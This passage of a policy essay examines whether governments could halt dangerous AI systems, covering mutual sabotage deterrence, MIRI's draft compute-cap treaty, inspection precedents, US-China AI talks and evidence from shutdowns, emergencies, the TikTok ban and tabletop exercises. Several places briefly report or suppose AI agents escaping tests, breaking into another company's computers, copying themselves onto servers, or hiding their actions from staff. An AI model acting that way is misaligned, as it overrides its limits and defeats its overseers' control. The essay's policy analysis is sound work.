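Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. AI improves gradually, and a government may not know which training run has crossed a red line, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, expects that states will be tempted to sabotage one another but considers the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

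Under the proposal, governments would tell each other in advance what would trigger each step of escalation. One possible red line is the point at which AI systems take over AI research and begin to improve themselves. But AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so a rival could not easily tell when humans had stopped making important contributions.

Even when the line is clear, a state that cannot see a rival's progress may strike too early or too late, and a state that suffers mysterious failures may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to have some view into each other's data centres, beyond what spies can learn. But a state that expects sabotage has good reason to keep its rival out, and Iran's treatment of the IAEA suggests that any openness could end after the first attack.

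MIRI also doubts that sabotage can stop a rival's progress. If a government damaged one data centre, the project could continue at another with a copy of the weights. Defenders of MAIM can reply that the largest training runs still need enormous sites that are hard to hide. This makes the threat of sabotage more credible against training than against a finished model, which can run in many places, some of which may be in neutral countries. UNIDIR warns that attacks on dispersed data centres could spread a war well beyond the states that started it.

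The most worrying objection is that these attacks could escalate. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours cyberattacks over missiles and recommends building data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents mutual deterrence as an alternative to racing, because both sides slow down. But it points out that companies may learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". In the illustrative figures above, this would remove the option with a positive result and leave the one that risks war.

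Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed the idea, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. Their prediction of threats is persuasive, since states have attacked nuclear programmes and now data centres. Stable deterrence is much less certain because it would depend on rivals sharing information and agreeing on limits, which would be hardest when each was preparing to attack the other.

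## International agreements to halt AI systems

There is no international agreement to halt AI systems. If there were, governments would not need to sabotage foreign systems to stop them. To work, an agreement would have to define what triggers a halt, such as a training run above a certain size or an AI system escaping its operators' control, and appoint a body to judge whether the trigger had occurred. Inspectors would need access to chips and data centres to check that everyone had stopped, and the agreement would have to penalise governments that refused to comply.

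Each government would also need legal authority at home to enforce an agreement. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that many treaties do not become enforceable domestic law until Congress passes legislation. If President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to stop a training run, he might still lack the power to make an American company obey.

### MIRI's draft agreement

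*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fuller plan, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this.

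The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans new training runs. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

To enforce these limits, governments would find existing AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside these facilities. Governments would use sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers to locate existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

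The 16-chip limit fits the training thresholds. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A secret site with 10,000 such chips would pass the higher threshold in little more than a day. Ten thousand is the low end of the estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024, so inspectors would need to find every large site.

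The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that training requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. Inspectors would interview researchers to check that they were not working on banned topics. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

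The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement. Member countries would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, then turn to diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If a country still pursued superintelligence, member countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, so this clause would not make sabotage or bombing any more lawful.

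Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the United States would lose its lead, inspectors would see commercial secrets, and governments would gain surveillance powers they could abuse. But they argue that a race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power in a few hands. They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

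The draft agreement would stop new training but leave existing models running, so it would come too late if one of them were already dangerous to run. The paper counts a model that could automate much of AI research as dangerous in this sense. AI already writes so much of the leading laboratories' code that negotiators would probably now have to consider the more intrusive controls on inference as well.

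### A treaty that waits for danger signs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a milder, "conditional" treaty under which developers could train models above a set size if they accepted audits of the models, their security and the company's management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

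Governments would find it easier to sign an agreement to halt only if a danger sign appeared, because they would give up little at first. But they would have to agree beforehand on what counts as unacceptable and who must stop. Suppose the danger sign were an AI agent escaping a test and breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If only the country responsible had to halt, it would have a strong reason to hide the incident. If everyone had to halt, Chinese laboratories would lose months of work because of an American mistake, and Beijing might argue that the incident wasn't serious enough to require a halt.

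Choosing a judge is also difficult. The paper lists institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. The Chinese government would be unlikely to let these institutes decide when its companies must stop.

To work, the conditional treaty might still need much of MIRI's monitoring system, though not its immediate ban. Once the danger sign appeared, inspectors would have days or weeks to confirm that training had stopped everywhere, so they would need to know in advance where the chips were.

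### Inspections under earlier treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the strongest inspection powers in any arms-control treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the suspect's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, although it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

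No member is known to have requested such an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. It could also expect a demand to inspect its own facilities in return. A US official who suspected a hidden Chinese data centre would have the same worries.

Governments have been much more willing to use routine inspections than challenge inspections. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out more than 300 in total without either having to accuse the other of anything. This supports the part of MIRI's plan that keeps inspectors at declared sites, and suggests that governments should not rely on challenge inspections to find hidden sites.

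Routine inspections can also stop when relations break down. New START inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of violations. The earlier START treaty of 1991 let either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. American models lead Chinese models by an average of only slightly more than six months, so an AI agreement with the same clause would give the remaining side little time to react.

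### What happened after inspectors found violations

| Country | First formal finding | First UN sanctions over it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, nuclear | April 1993 | October 2006, after its first nuclear test | It still has nuclear weapons |
| Iran, nuclear | September 2005 | December 2006 | A 2015 deal limited enrichment; the United States left it in 2018, and Iran began breaking the limits in 2019 |
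| Syria, chemical | August 2016 | None; Russia and China vetoed them in February 2017 | It lost its vote in the convention's governing bodies in 2021 |

In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused to let them visit two undeclared sites, and the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council. The council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. After the agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

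Iran faced sanctions much sooner, and they helped bring about the 2015 deal. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it. The IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations on June 12, 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. UN sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

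The inspectors found violations in all three cases. Enforcement depended on whether the permanent members of the Security Council could agree, since each can veto sanctions. The United States and China could probably punish a small country that defied an AI agreement, if both wanted to, but neither could use the council against the other. If one cheated, the other's main remedy would be to impose its own sanctions or resume development.

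### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have discussed AI risks but have announced no plan to halt AI systems. The Biden administration held a round of talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

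On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two countries agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). President Xi's state visit to Washington afterward produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives much the same terms as the White House statement.

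President Trump rejected closer cooperation almost at once. He told reporters on September 26 that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he said three days later that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead.

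His officials kept working on the channel. On November 10 Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and would be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

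Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement, which goes further than Trump's quoted words. Trump also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, and his administration had tightened chip restrictions three days earlier. By early December, no public report appeared to confirm that the separate November round had taken place.

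China's official position on loss of control sounds more favourable to an agreement. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles, and Xi has raised human control with Trump at two summits. These statements do not commit China to inspections or limits. They also suit a country that is behind, since the leader would lose more from a halt. Still, Chinese negotiators can discuss the subject without departing from their government's policy.

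### Would rivals cooperate in an emergency?

The best reason to expect rivals to cooperate is that an AI system nobody controls could harm them both. Rivals have acted together quickly before. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Within 24 days of the attack, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, even though they supported opposite sides in its civil war. By the following June, ships had taken away the last of the chemicals Syria had declared. But Syria had not declared everything, and neither the United States nor Russia had to give up any weapons of its own.

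COVID-19 is a less encouraging precedent. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before China released the genome in January 2020, and the pandemic soon became another source of hostility between China and the United States. Crisis lines can also fail. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

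How far the two governments would cooperate probably depends on what they would have to give up. If an escaped agent were copying itself onto servers in both countries, each government could shut down only the copies on its own territory, and each would benefit if the other did the same. A warning would reveal little that the other government could not discover itself, and could save days of working out whose agent it was. The new channel between them could be useful in such a case even without a treaty.

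The United States and China would be much less likely to cooperate if an American laboratory found that its most advanced unreleased model was hiding its actions from staff. Warning Beijing would reveal how capable the model was and that its makers were struggling to control it, which might encourage China to steal it or speed up its own work. A halt in China as well would require inspections that the two countries have not begun to negotiate. The US government could try to stop the model at home and tell Beijing later, or not at all.

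## How willing governments are to use these powers

A government may have the authority and means to stop an AI system but decide not to. No government is known to have faced an AI disaster with mass deaths, so the best evidence of willingness comes from similar decisions, such as cutting off the internet, declaring an emergency or banning a popular app. Officials have also rehearsed AI crises in exercises.

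### Internet shutdowns

Many governments readily switch off technology that their citizens depend on. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now, counted 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The count includes complete blackouts, blocks on single platforms and deliberate slowing of connections. Myanmar had 95 shutdowns and India 65, together just over half the total. Pakistan had 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11.

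| Reason | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Half of the internet shutdowns during elections were also responses to protests. In Togo, the authorities slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for two months after protests against a new constitution. Indian law requires governments to publish their shutdown orders. Outside India, governments publicly admitted to only a third of the shutdowns they imposed in response to protests.

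A government may shut down the internet over a fairly small problem. Iraqi authorities cut the whole country's internet 36 times between May and September 2025 to stop students from cheating on exams. They had done this in earlier years, and telecommunications companies knew how to carry out the order.

Rosson and Anthonio rely on technical measurements and news reports, so they may miss some shutdowns. They also count a whole exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's 36 national and 16 regional cuts count as six. More fundamentally, their data cover only cases where governments acted. Nobody knows how often governments considered a shutdown and held back, so the figures cannot show how likely a government is to act in a crisis.

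These shutdowns do suggest which AI systems are most at risk. Most happened when rulers or armies were fighting opponents or facing crowds. A chatbot that helped protesters organise before an election would probably worry such governments more than one that gave dangerous advice about chemistry.

### When governments declare emergencies

Declaring a state of emergency gives a government extra powers, usually at the expense of parliament, the courts and citizens. At least 137 countries had one at some point between 1985 and 2014, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*

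In *This time is different?* (2021), the same two economists, Bjørnskov and Voigt, used the COVID-19 pandemic to compare governments that faced a similar threat at the same time. Ninety-nine governments, about half the world's total, had declared an emergency by May 10, 2020. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each country's constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and how much power it would gain, then used daily data from 158 countries to see what predicted a declaration.

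Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency during the epidemic if doing so gave them more power. How hard the constitution made it to declare one had no clear effect. A rise in recorded infections also made a declaration significantly more likely, which contradicts their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Governments seem to have responded both to the epidemic and to the chance to gain power.

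Formal emergency declarations are also an imperfect measure of willingness, because a government that already has strong powers has less need to declare an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India imposed a strict national lockdown without declaring one. Similarly, the US Commerce Department could act against Anthropic in June without a declaration because it already had export-control powers.

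Other emergencies show a similar mix of motives. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of 79 countries, found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more terrorist attacks but less likely to do so in an election year, and suggests that leaders expected voters to dislike it. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that more people died after natural disasters in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency power, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible reason is that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries that give their leaders such powers may also differ in other ways that lead to more deaths.

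Most governments stay within the law when they declare an emergency. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, or 13%, unlawful. Those 115 would be at step four of the override scale. Declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because this added a requirement that leaders could violate.

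### Abuses during the pandemic

The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, tracked how governments used their powers during the pandemic. Its study *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) scored 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021 on seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, abusive enforcement and limits on parliament or the media. At their worst, 44 governments committed major violations, 57 moderate ones and 30 minor ones, while 13 committed none.

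By these figures, about half of the 69 democracies committed moderate or major violations at some point, compared with 88% of the 75 other countries. The average score improved from 0.24 to 0.18 over the period, on a scale where 1 is worst. Many governments therefore went too far early on and later pulled back.

Courts restrained governments in some countries. In Malawi, they ruled that the president could not impose a national lockdown without parliament. But in El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary detentions and later organised a purge of the judges. A president like Bukele might also defy a ruling in favour of an AI company.

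The index measures abuse of power, not readiness to act. A government could close every school and restaurant through lawful, temporary and proportionate orders and still score zero. The index is therefore better evidence of how far governments stretch rules in a crisis than of whether they would shut down a dangerous AI system.

### TikTok, a ban the government did not enforce

In the TikTok case, the US government had a clear law and chose not to apply it. In April 2024 Congress voted overwhelmingly to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business within 270 days. Otherwise, app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for carrying the app. On January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline, the US Supreme Court upheld the law 9–0 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*).

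The law worked at first, and TikTok went offline on the evening of January 18 because its suppliers feared the fines. The next day President-elect Donald Trump promised that companies would face no penalties for keeping it online. TikTok returned 14 hours after it began to shut down, according to *A TikTok Ban Timeline* (Bernard, 2025).

Apple and Google were more cautious, and restored TikTok to their app stores only on February 13, after receiving written assurances. Attorney General Bondi had told both companies that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims against them (Bondi 2025). In a later letter, the US Department of Justice told Google that the company "has committed no violation of the Act". Ten companies received letters like these, according to a list published by Lawfare.

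President Trump kept postponing enforcement while his administration negotiated a sale with China. In September 2025 he certified that a "qualified divestiture" was under way, though Lawfare raised serious questions about whether the deal met the law's requirements. A new joint venture took over parts of TikTok's American operations on January 22, 2026, just over a year after the ban took effect. Trump had first ordered ByteDance to sell in 2020, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

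The law allowed a 90-day extension if a sale was in progress. The Justice Department argued that the president could delay longer because an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his duties in foreign affairs and national security. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, replies that Congress also has power over foreign commerce and that the department was in effect vetoing the law after it had passed. Rozenshtein's argument is stronger because the time limit was clear. The long delay therefore belongs at step four of the override scale.

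If Congress passed an AI shutdown law, a president could decline to enforce it, as happened with the TikTok ban. The Supreme Court had ruled that the government could ban the app, but TikTok had about 170 million American users, and by January 2025 the president wanted to save it.

### How officials behaved in AI exercises

RAND ran its *Infinite Potential* exercise on uncontrolled AI agents four times in 2025. The 50 participants were seven current or former senior US officials, ten other current or former government staff, and 33 analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

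Players in all four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure. They hesitated mainly because they did not know who was responsible, which systems were infected, or whether the government could shut down only the infected ones. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but would have needed China's help at once if an AI agent had acted alone. They could agree more easily on steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres. The possibility of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruption.

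*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, that gave officials a harder political choice. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' own government had funded the company that made it.

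The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They could not reliably test the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer would also mean admitting that the government had backed the wrong company or supervised it badly. In the second half, criminals gained access to an open-weight model with similar abilities and few safeguards, so the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's maker.

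Exercises like these are becoming common. Girven reported that RAND had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office in 2025. Players do not have to face angry businesses or voters afterwards, so they may be bolder than real ministers. Their confusion about what was happening is probably more realistic than their boldness, because a real crisis would bring even more conflicting information.

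### Opinion polls and forecasts

Klaassen and Frazier cite a Politico poll from September 2026, after that summer's incidents with AI agents, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity". Half said AI development should be paused.

The support for a pause that people express in a poll may not last once they lose something they use. Respondents did not have to choose between a pause and keeping their chatbot, or between a pause and letting China take the lead. TikTok's critics in Congress also had broad support until the app was about to disappear.

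According to Giella, the Alliance for Secure AI said its pre-election poll found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. This is weaker evidence because the group was campaigning on the issue and few people would say they oppose safety. Candidates could also satisfy such voters by promising more testing, without supporting a forced shutdown.

Good forecasts of government action are harder to find. The best known, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, is an argument rather than a calculated probability. He predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that officials would not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups once they understood it. By December 2026 the government had taken more interest, as he expected, but still relied on private companies.

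### What pushes leaders to act

Deaths can prompt governments to act when a forecast of deaths has not. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US aviation regulator then estimated that, without a fix to the plane's software, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, and within three days China, the European Union and the United States had all grounded the model. Officials may wait in the same way if they have only a laboratory's estimate of what its AI system might do.

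Governments sometimes use these powers even when nobody at home has died. On March 15, 2011, four days after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan, Germany's government announced that it would temporarily close the country's seven oldest reactors. Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the reactors' working lives only months earlier. Nobody in Germany had been hurt, but many Germans opposed nuclear power and an important state election was 12 days away. A court later ruled the closure of one plant unlawful, partly because its owner had not had a proper hearing. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that elections discourage emergency declarations after terrorism, but an election can encourage a shutdown when voters want one.

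A threat to the state can be enough for a government to use these powers, even before an attack. The US government did so in June because it feared that foreign militaries would use Claude Fable 5 for hacking. Conflict and protest are also by far the most common causes of internet shutdowns, which is cruder evidence of the same tendency.

Governments can act more easily when one company is to blame, because officials know where to send the order. Having a single target helped in June, but it was not enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI admitted responsibility, and Washington eventually settled on the one-page White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation after the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised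 the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic in June, which may help explain why it treated the two companies so differently.

### What holds them back

American leaders cite rivalry with China more often than any other reason for not slowing AI down, and Trump cited it in September to reject closer cooperation with Beijing. But fear of Chinese hackers also helped justify the June order, and fear of Chinese influence led to the TikTok law. The administration then left that law unenforced, partly because TikTok had become a bargaining chip in trade talks with China. Rivalry seems to make leaders less willing to restrain their country's AI industry as a whole, but more willing to stop a particular system they think China could exploit.

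The more an economy depends on a technology, the more damage a shutdown does. Germany could close seven reactors because other power stations made up the difference. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the Commerce Department acted, so few businesses relied on it, and Anthropic still offered older models. A government would find it much harder to act against a model that had been running hospitals and banks for two years.

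The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that the case for European alternatives such as Mistral, a French AI company, is stronger because Washington can cut off Europe's access to American models on its own. Such alternatives could give Europe more authority and reach over the models it uses, but the FlowGPT exercise suggests that a European government might be slower to act against a company it had helped to build.

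The effect of lobbying is harder to isolate. Rozenshtein suggests that a major campaign donor's large stake in ByteDance may have influenced Trump's decision on TikTok, but he does not prove it, and Trump had other reasons to save a popular app. The chief executives who signed the White House accord also had unusual access to Trump, but he already opposed strict rules. Companies can also lobby for action against a competitor or partner. Amazon, whose warning preceded the June order, sells its own AI models.

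Uncertain evidence gave the players in RAND's exercise a reason to wait, but it doesn't always stop officials. In November 2026, after outages at Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration revived calls for AI kill switches, the government investigated and concluded that a cyberattack had not caused the outages, according to Giella. But in June, officials forced a model offline within about a day of hearing about a disputed jailbreak. How much proof a government wants seems to depend on how much it would lose by acting and whether it trusts the company.

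### Democracies and autocracies

An autocrat can order a shutdown without worrying much about judges, journalists or the next election. But judges, journalists and elections also help a government learn about danger and give it a reason to respond. For example, Germany closed nuclear reactors that had not failed. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat, and they restarted two of the plant's three surviving reactors before the end of the year.

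China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did. China had less to lose, because Boeing was an American company and Chinese airlines could blame a foreign manufacturer. That difference may explain the timing better than China's political system does.

Studies of emergency declarations don't show that autocracies act sooner than democracies. Among countries whose governments had little power to rule by decree, 79% of democracies declared a COVID-19 emergency, whether the declaration would bring them a lot of extra power or only a little. For autocracies, the figure was 57% when it would bring a lot and 18% when it would bring a little. Democracies may have needed a formal declaration more often, since an autocrat can impose a lockdown without one. Counts of internet shutdowns are also hard to use to rank governments by willingness. India, which holds competitive elections,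 had 65 shutdowns and China only two, but China already blocks many foreign platforms permanently, so it has less need for sudden cuts.

Democracies and autocracies differ more clearly in how they use their powers. Autocracies were more likely to break their own constitutions when declaring emergencies, and they committed more violations during the pandemic. Emergencies can also weaken a democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75% more likely under a state of emergency, although the underlying crisis may have caused some of the damage. Bjørnskov and Voigt could not distinguish the behaviour of autocracies in an emergency from that of democracies whose constitutions give the government very broad emergency powers.
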